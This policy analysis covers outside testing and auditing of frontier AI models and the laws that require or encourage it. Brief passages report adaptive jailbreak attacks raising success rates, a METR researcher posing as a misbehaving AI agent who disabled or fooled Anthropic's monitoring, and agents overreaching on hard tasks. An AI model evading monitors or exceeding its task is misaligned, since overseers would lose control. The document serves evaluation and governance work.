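**Identical or tailored tests.** Identical prompts can handicap some models even on ordinary tasks, as in the insurer's trial, and they work especially badly for attacks. OpenAI tested Claude with the exact conversations its testers had developed to trip up OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, because the testers hadn't looked for Claude's weaknesses. PRISM Eval, a testing company that studied jailbreaks for MLCommons, found that techniques that worked on one system often worked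 less well on another. By adapting its attacks, it raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An evaluator should develop new attacks for each model and put the same effort into each. For ordinary tasks, it can report one score under common settings and another under settings that each lab chose before seeing the questions.

An evaluator comparing several models has to decide whether to give each one the same number of attack attempts or the same budget. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of getting past either of two models, but each attempt costs $2 on one and $0.50 on the other. With $1,000 for each model, the evaluator can make 500 attempts on the expensive model and 2,000 on the cheap one. If the attempts are independent, it has a 39% chance of breaking the expensive model at least once and an 86% chance of breaking the cheap one, even though they are equally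 robust. A fixed number of attempts would give both models the same chance of being broken. A fixed budget is more realistic if the project is about criminals, who also have to pay for their attempts.

A lab that gives evaluators more access may look worse because they can find more problems. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they would an AI model's reasoning. METR's update describes no such test at Google, Meta or OpenAI, whose monitors may be better or worse. A project should publish what access each lab gave, so that readers don't assume that a company with fewer reported problems is safer.

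Labs should be able to point out factual errors before publication, but this can bias the comparison. Suppose an evaluator records 40 failures for each of two models, and 10 of each 40 are grading mistakes. If only one lab checks its results and appeals, its model will appear to have 30 failures and the other 40. Labs also have no reason to report mistakes in their own favour. The evaluator should reread a random sample of every model's answers, including those it marked as safe, and apply any change in the scoring rules to all the models.

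Leaving company names out of the results may persuade nervous labs to join and speak openly, but a buyer can't use a result for "Company C". MLCommons omits names from reports on benchmarks still in development and publishes named grades once a benchmark is finished. METR's update gives its main conclusions for the four companies as a group. Participants need to agree on a naming policy before anyone knows the scores, because afterward the lab with the lowest score will have a reason to ask for anonymity.

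Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings at the same time, so neither could edit its own in response to the other's. In a larger project, fixing the date in advance also stops a lab from advertising a good result early or delaying a bad one. The date should be soon, because newer models may be released before the findings are published. When the two companies published in August 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which neither company's findings covered.

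### AILuminate and the worry about a softened method

Labs that help write a test may write one they can pass. The MLCommons benchmark AILuminate is a useful case because its industry participants are documented.

The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 private for official tests. A group of AI models evaluates the answers, and people check a small share. Each chatbot then gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

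MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most of the grades compare a chatbot with two openly available systems, which serve as the reference. If the reference gave bad answers to 2% of the private prompts, or 240, a chatbot with between 120 and 360 bad answers would be "Good", so a chatbot can earn that grade while doing somewhat worse than an ordinary free model. "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1%, so a chatbot would need fewer than 12 bad answers to earn it.

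Labs whose models resist jailbreaks would like a jailbreak section, which the other labs would rather leave out. The only tasks they would all want to leave out are those that all their models fail, so those are the omissions to look for. The first version of AILuminate had no expert attackers and no conversations longer than one question and answer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and say that a skilled attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports their claim, reporting that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use but that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

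That omission made everyone look better, as softening the method would have. But a new benchmark with limited funding might well have left out the same things anyway, and MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark. The draft focuses on openly available models and doesn't name them, so it doesn't yet put much pressure on companies that sell closed models.

The method's designers tuned its automatic graders to avoid passing unsafe answers, so the graders wrongly fail many safe ones. The resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade, so the difference between "Good" and "Very Good" may mean little to a buyer. Companies are not allowed to train a model simply to refuse the test's topics, or to advertise a grade for a system whose safety features differ from those of the one tested. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban.

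The choice of companies is a weaker point. MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, but sponsors could choose whether to be included, so one that expected a poor grade could stay out. The evidence so far suggests that AILuminate's designers made the test easier to pass than real attacks would be to withstand, but there is no proof that companies pushed them to.

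Evaluators can use the labs' knowledge without giving them a veto by asking for written comments on a draft, publishing those comments and making the decisions themselves. Adding some tasks that every current model fails would also help.

### Singapore's pairs of deployers and testers

Singapore's government instead arranged tests of finished applications. In February 2025, its media and technology regulator and the regulator's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began matching companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes 17 such companies and 16 testers, from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the applications were for internal use and five served outside users. The foundation required each application to be live or soon to be live, and each tester to come from outside the company that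 had built or deployed the application.

Most deployers worried about accuracy, rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most needed custom test data, and none had suitable data available. Testers often used AI models to grade the answers because people alone could not keep up, but found that the AI graders needed careful checking against human judgement.

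A follow-on scheme began on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Deployers get advice, introductions to testers and possibly a contribution to the testing fee. Testers get a real case to practise on and a chance to win customers. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* states that deployers and testers keep test results confidential, even from the organisers, unless they agree otherwise. Participants publish only limited details, such as the test design and the difficulties they met. They can decline to involve regulators, and they shouldn't expect a certificate.

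These terms make it easy to join, and the scheme has lasted. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports 13 new pairs, including the Singapore Academy of Law and Resaro, which tested a question-answering tool for the academy. But outsiders can't tell which applications did well, or whether a tester hoping for repeat business was too lenient. The published cases are most useful to companies planning their own tests, because they show how others in the same industry chose their data and pass marks.

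### What a buyer or funder gets, and what is missing

Testing several companies' models can show whether a problem is limited to one company, which a report on a single company can't. METR found in work across four developers that agents routinely overreach on hard tasks, so a funder might sensibly pay for research that any lab could use. If only one lab had the problem, the funder could leave that lab to fix it. A buyer can also use the results to rule out a model that does much worse than its competitors under the same conditions.

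The buyer will still need to test models on its own work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the two companies thought their exercise would help businesses choose suitable models. That seems optimistic, because they switched off some safeguards and put models in deliberately difficult situations, and few businesses will buy an assistant to use under those conditions.

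Another weakness of using one evaluator for every model is that the evaluator's mistakes affect all the results. Several evaluators working on one method can expose such mistakes. Government AI safety institutes have tried this in three joint exercises. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the latest, in which the institutes pooled their technical and language skills to test agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

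The companies that most need testing may also be absent. METR's assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades in its summer index. A funder that relied on METR's findings would learn nothing about how those three supervise their own agents.

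## What the law requires now and what is pending

METR's comparison covered four developers that agreed to take part. A law could extend outside testing to developers that would rather avoid it, but few laws do yet. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires the developer of a general-purpose model to let an outsider test it before release. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028, and the EU already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. Most other measures are voluntary or are bills that have not passed.

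### Testing a model or auditing a company

Some of these measures call for outside tests of a model, for example to measure how often it can break into a computer system, while others call for outside audits of a company's controls.

Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises that staff will test every new model on a set of hacking tasks and delay the release of any model that solves more than 20% of them. An auditor would look for evidence that staff ran the test on time and acted on the result. If the tasks measured hacking ability poorly, the auditor could find perfect compliance while nobody knew whether the model was dangerous. Testing the model could reveal its hacking ability, but not whether the company would notice an AI agent misusing that ability on the company's own network.

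An annual audit could not clear each model before release. At OpenAI's recent pace of about one flagship model every eleven weeks, a developer would release four or five models between audits. Annual audits are better suited to procedures, which change more slowly.

| Measure | Applies to | What the check covers | Who checks | Start or status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Independent auditor | In force, enforced since July 2023 | Up to $1,500 per violation |
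| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and the developer's handling of risk | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the code of practice | In force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside check | Nobody outside, but developers must disclose any evaluators they use | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
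| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside check | Nobody outside | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety practices and legal compliance | Independent auditor | Law starts in 2027, audits in 2028 | See the Act |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Child safety | Outside auditor | Signed September 2026 | See the Act |
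| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration | The state | Signed September 2026 | No right to offer audits while unregistered |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign one | Models, for national security risks | Federal government | Voluntary, under way | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Models, for hacking ability | Federal government | Voluntary, framework finished August 2026 | None |
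| White House accord | Six companies | Whether internal controls work | External auditor | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Warner's Senate bill | Frontier developers | New models and safety plans | New federal safety board | Blocked September 2026 | See the bill |
| Hawley's S. 2938 | Developers of "advanced" AI systems | Models, for dangerous behaviour | Department of Energy | In committee | At least $1 million a day |
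| House FRONTIER Act | "Very large" frontier developers | Safety framework and governance | Licensed private bodies | Bill text of July 2026 | See the bill |

New York could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Hawley's bill would fine a developer at least $365 million for a year of noncompliance.

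### Duties already in force

The oldest of these mandates, New York City's Local Law 144, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor result and still comply, though anyone who sues for discrimination may be able to use that result as evidence.

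California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, which it defines by the computing power used in training, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The law works like the disclosure in the unravelling model, so its effect on demand for evaluators depends on whether anyone thinks less of a developer that reports no third-party evaluation.

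The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act lets them do this testing themselves.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception may matter because few organisations can do this work. The code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release and not to retaliate against good-faith testing,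 which resembles the safe harbour that researchers have sought in the United States.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the findings of an evaluator the developer chose may not be final.

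The Act has separate rules for AI models and the products that use them. It classes some uses of these products as "high-risk", such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most companies that sell products for these uses will assess their own compliance and won't need to hire an outside evaluator, but some biometric systems and regulated products, such as medical devices, need an outside body's approval. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

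### State laws that start later

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't require an outside audit.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual third-party audits of AI developers. According to the Transparency Coalition's October 2026 overview, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and update it every year. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces those risks, its cybersecurity and its internal governance. Developers must also publish a report on each new or modified frontier model before deploying it. The audit checks whether they meet these duties, and the law sets rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the results.

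The coalition compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on a client's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The case shows that approving false claims can destroy an auditor, but also that this risk didn't deter Andersen. Accountants also have settled rules to check accounts against, whereas the coalition acknowledges that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, published by NIST in 2023, is voluntary. The coalition campaigns for audit laws and advised Illinois lawmakers on the wording of SB 315, so it has reason to stress the comparison's strengths.

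In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check AI developers. The Transparency Coalition's account of the signed law doesn't mention the liability exemption that the bill once offered, so developers would need to check the final text before relying on one.

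AB 1405 creates the registry, and only auditors on it may sell or carry out AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. This could affect small buyers as well as frontier developers. A company that orders any outside test in California should ask whether the work counts as an audit under the law and, if so, whether the evaluator is registered. Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. If the standards are good, they could help with a problem DSIT found in Britain, where buyers have no system for checking that an assurance service works.

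Newsom also signed SB 1119, which does require outside audits. Lau and colleagues report that companies offering companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, must have their child safety audited and must maintain parental controls and procedures for users in crisis. This mandate is narrower than Illinois's, but it depends on a product's purpose instead of how much computing power went into its model, so it could reach small companies that no frontier law covers.

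Virginia's HB 797 is further from creating any duty, because it only directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent verification organisations and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

A court could also impose an outside check. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If Florida wins, OpenAI could face a stricter requirement than any in these laws.

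### Federal testing before release

The US government tests many frontier models, but only with their developers' consent. On 5 May 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so evaluators can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

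CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. A developer can learn about a model's dangers from CAISI and fix them, but a buyer may never see the results. CAISI's testing is therefore a limited signal of quality, though a developer can truthfully advertise that the government tested its model.

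President Trump added a second route in June. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

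A model qualifies as "covered" because of its advanced cyber capabilities, which officials measure with classified benchmarks. A hospital therefore couldn't use the order's testing to find out whether a model gives safe medical advice. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had completed the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

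The Congressional Research Service warns that the order could leave gaps if important developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that taking part could expose developers to probing questions about how they built and tested their models, which gives them a reason to decline.

The second complaint is that nobody outside the National Security Agency (NSA) can catch its mistakes in deciding which models are covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu observes that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and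 restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they depend on government money, and Liu's plan would have the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department, choose them. These assessors would therefore help more with technical errors than with pressure from the agency whose decisions they check.

The order is voluntary, but the administration's approach as a whole is less so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The risk of such a suspension gives developers a reason to show the government their models early, even though no law requires it.

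### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its main terms. Each company would introduce "robust internal controls" and engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they were working. A committee of its board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The companies also promised teams dedicated to overseeing the controls.

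As written in September, this was an audit of controls. An auditor could complete it by checking that a company monitors its AI agents and responds to alarms, without testing any model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. They also quote two researchers at the University of Southern California. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after several hacking incidents involving AI models. Shri Narayanan, an engineer, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

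At first the commitments had no deadlines. A White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

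The order of these dates is awkward. The auditors could start work a month before the companies have even minimum standards to be checked against. As Stan points out, the audits have no completion deadline, so the board committees could also meet before the auditors have anything to report, and their first meetings may deal mostly with plans. Four weeks is also little time to choose an auditor and negotiate the access and independence that would make its findings worth having.

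The December statement does not make clear what the auditors will examine. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the commitment to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean testing models, or it could be loose wording for the audit of controls that the companies agreed to in September. The planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". A convincing audit of them would probably require both kinds of work, such as having someone play a misbehaving agent to test whether the monitors detect it, as METR did at Anthropic.

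### Other voluntary pledges

Two of the six companies have promised more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but made no similar promise, according to Lau and colleagues. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or longer and can examine both its models and its controls, so this pledge could produce better evidence than the accord does. But the pledge is easier to withdraw, because each company makes it alone.

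Four subscribers to AI services soon challenged the pledges in a proposed class action, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The complaint concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of an evaluator. Still, companies planning a joint test may want a lawyer to check that they don't also agree on when to release their models.

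Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory can decide when a test is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

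### Bills in Congress

On the day of the accord, the Senate declined to consider a bill that would have required outside review. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill, proposed by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security rules. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

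Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and the outcome doesn't show how many senators support it. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, argued that companies preparing enormous share sales could not be trusted to put safety before their investors. Cruz replied that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and cited the race with China. The two sides disagree about who should judge a model and whether anyone should have to submit one.

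Delay is a drawback of the bill. For a developer that releases a model every eleven weeks, 45 days is more than half the time between releases. The developer could shorten the delay by finishing its own testing and preparing for launch during that time, but only if the version it gave the board was close enough to the final one for the results to apply.

Some Republicans also favour compulsory testing. In September, Josh Hawley called for mandatory tests before release, citing national security. His bill, S. 2938, introduced a year earlier, would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment and would fine companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, *AI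 panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September. Cruz said at the time that he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

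Senator Warner's office (2026) also announced a narrower bill in July, under which NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying AI models as part of an effort against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The bill would bar federal agencies from buying systems capable of producing either. Vendors to the government would then need to show that their systems can't produce such material, whether or not the broader bills pass.

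The House has leaned towards audits of companies. Under the 22 July text of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed independent verification organisations would review very large frontier developers and assess the "adequacy" of their safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring. Judging adequacy involves more than checking compliance. In the example of the hacking tasks, an auditor could object that the tasks were a poor measure, even if the company had followed its framework exactly.

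The Senate draft would override state AI laws. In June, six House members from both parties published a discussion draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed such a suspension in early 2027 and it covered SB 315, Illinois would lose its audits for 2028 and 2029.

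## Testing before the law requires it

Some developers may want an auditor now even though Illinois' compulsory audits may never begin, because a possible mandate changes what a company gains from testing before the law requires it.

### Reasons to start early

An early audit shows a company what it would fail in a mandatory one. For example, an auditor who wants to know why the company released a model last spring will ask for notes made at the time, which staff can't write afterward. A company that finds this gap in its records two years before a mandate has time to start keeping them.

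A company that commissions an audit before the law requires one can also keep its mistakes fairly private. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that an auditor under the Illinois law must identify any material deviations from the statute. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send the report to the state's attorney general. These disclosure requirements don't apply to an earlier, voluntary audit.

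Good auditors may be hard to hire once a mandate is close. Before Illinois' governor had signed the law, the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions was already advising developers to contact auditors "before the market becomes contested". *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) explains the shortage. Large accounting firms know how to audit controls but haven't yet built frontier-model expertise into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research ties to the developers they would audit. Illinois bars developers from hiring auditors with which they share a financial interest. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they gain if developers worry about a shortage. However, all six companies in the White House accord are looking for auditors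 this month.

Hiring a firm early can undermine a later audit, though. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that if a firm helps design a company's safety controls, its objectivity in auditing them becomes doubtful. A company should therefore decide at the start whether it wants a firm as its adviser or its future auditor.

Companies that start early may also influence the standard. Officials writing audit rules will probably look for methods that already work, and a company that has been audited can show them one, most likely from an audit it passed. Companies can also lobby over which products a law covers. In New York, industry lobbying shaped the definition of the hiring tools that need a bias audit, according to research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

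Voluntary audits might also persuade legislators that they don't need to act, but a company that commissions one shares this benefit with its rivals. Suppose a law would cost each of six developers $10 million, and each voluntary audit lowers the chance of that law by two percentage points. A developer that pays $1 million for an audit saves an expected $200,000, while its five rivals save an expected $1 million in total without paying anything. If all six commission audits and the effects add up, each pays $1 million and saves an expected $1.2 million. A joint pledge can therefore make sense for companies that wouldn't commission an audit alone.

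Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation after the White House accord, a voluntary pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge prevented a law, because the administration already preferred a voluntary approach in June.

Finally, a company that already pays for audits may want its rivals to pay too. A $1 million audit costs 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $10 million. Recent frontier AI laws mostly exempt companies that small. Under a $500 million revenue threshold like California's, the audit would cost a covered company at most 0.2% of its revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of the market. The motive is more plausible where a rule has no such threshold, or where customers start to expect small vendors to meet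 requirements that legally apply only to large ones.

### When an early audit pays

The main reason to wait is that the final standard may differ from the one the company prepared for. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York City passed its hiring law in late 2021, then delayed it twice and went through two rounds of rule-making before it took effect in July 2023. Each audit counts for only a year, so an employer that finished one in the spring of 2022 would have needed another by the time the law took effect.

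Suppose an audit costs a developer $1 million now and brings in $0.2 million of profit from extra sales, for a net cost of $0.8 million. If the law later requires an audit and this one qualifies, the developer saves $2 million by avoiding rushed repairs and a delayed launch. The audit is therefore worth buying if the chance of both happening is above 40% ($0.8 million divided by $2 million).

That joint chance is the chance of a mandate multiplied by the chance that the audit fits it. If an early audit has a 50% chance of fitting the final standard, a mandate must be more than 80% likely for the audit to be worth its cost. If the chance of fitting is 80%, a mandate need only be more than 50% likely. If the chance of fitting is below 40%, the audit loses money even when a mandate is certain.

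The company may have a cheaper option, such as a private review of its records and controls. Suppose the review costs $0.2 million, brings in no sales, and saves $0.8 million if a mandate comes and the work meets its requirements.

| Joint chance that a mandate comes and accepts the work | Expected gain from the full audit | Expected gain from the private review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.40 million | −$0.04 million |
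| 30% | −$0.20 million | $0.04 million |
| 40% | $0 | $0.12 million |
| 50% | $0.20 million | $0.20 million |
| 70% | $0.60 million | $0.36 million |

The review is the better purchase between 25% and 50%, even though the full audit covers its cost at 40%. The audit is better only above 50%.

Waiting can also be better than auditing early, even when the early audit has a positive expected gain. Suppose a mandate is 90% likely and an early audit has a 50% chance of meeting its requirements. Auditing now has an expected gain of $0.1 million. If the company waits until the rules are final, it can commission an audit that is certain to meet them. That audit still costs $1 million and saves less, say $1.5 million, because less time remains for repairs. It brings in no sales, because rivals will have audits too. The company pays for it only if the mandate arrives, so the expected gain from waiting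 is 90% of $0.5 million, or $0.45 million.

Illinois already requires audits of large developers, so the main doubts there are whether Congress will suspend the requirement and whether an early audit will meet it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the Illinois audit as a modest check of whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. A developer knows what its framework says, so it can commission that check now, and the result could fit the requirement fairly well. The same audit would be less useful under the House bill whose test is whether a framework is adequate, and it might not count at all if the law later disqualified the auditor.

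A company like Larkfield, with no audit mandate expected, can leave the $2 million out of its calculation. Its decision again depends on whether the audit will bring in enough sales.

### What happened with New York City's hiring tools

New York City's law gives the best evidence of how companies respond to an AI audit mandate. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits that employers are supposed to publish. The students checked 391 employers, mostly recruiters of Cornell University graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices to job applicants from 13, about 3%. Only 11 had published both.

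These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer that uses no automated hiring tool has nothing to publish. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so a mandate can reduce the use of a product without leading to more testing.

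Publishing an audit that a claimant could use in court may be riskier for an employer than breaking the law by withholding it. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost an employer much more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups in the reports were below 0.8, the level US regulators often treat as a warning sign, although auditors said many tools on the market fall short of it. Applicants can't assume that an employer that publishes nothing is hiding a bad result, because it may not use a tool at all. Employers therefore don't face the usual pressure to publish in order to avoid that suspicion.

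Enforcement was also weak. The city relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. New York's State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* recounts. The city had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The decision to audit early therefore depends on the chance that a mandate will both take effect and be enforced. An employer that was certain the law would take effect but saw only a 10% chance that anyone would check had little reason to prepare.

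Some companies had their software audited without being required to. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law doesn't cover. Those vendors presumably wanted to reassure the employers who buy their tools. This suggests that requiring buyers to get audits can lead sellers to get them too, although five reports are a small sample.

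The law created a small market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Three firms produced more than half of the reports, according to AI Audits USA. The law's example gives some support to the idea that companies shape a standard before it becomes binding. There is little sign that companies rushed to learn early or book auditors, and no sign that anyone used the law to burden a rival.

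### How securities law built a market for auditors

Financial auditing is a more successful precedent. After the 1929 stock market crash, Congress passed the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, which made independent audits a condition of selling shares to the public. Malackowski and Malackowski observe that Congress tried to decide who was qualified to examine companies, rather than which companies were sound. The profession developed independence rules and documented methods, and a named partner signs each audit.

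Accountants already audited many large companies before 1933, so the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 expanded an existing profession. AI has no equivalent profession yet. The acts also created different incentives from New York City's bias audit law. A company couldn't sell its shares without an audit, and it had to file the results in a public register. Investors could also sue accountants who had approved misleading figures, so accountants had reason to be careful. New York City has no central register of bias audits, and an employer that published nothing could go on hiring.

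It took much longer to secure the quality of audits than the demand for them. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Compulsory audits had existed for almost 70 years by then.
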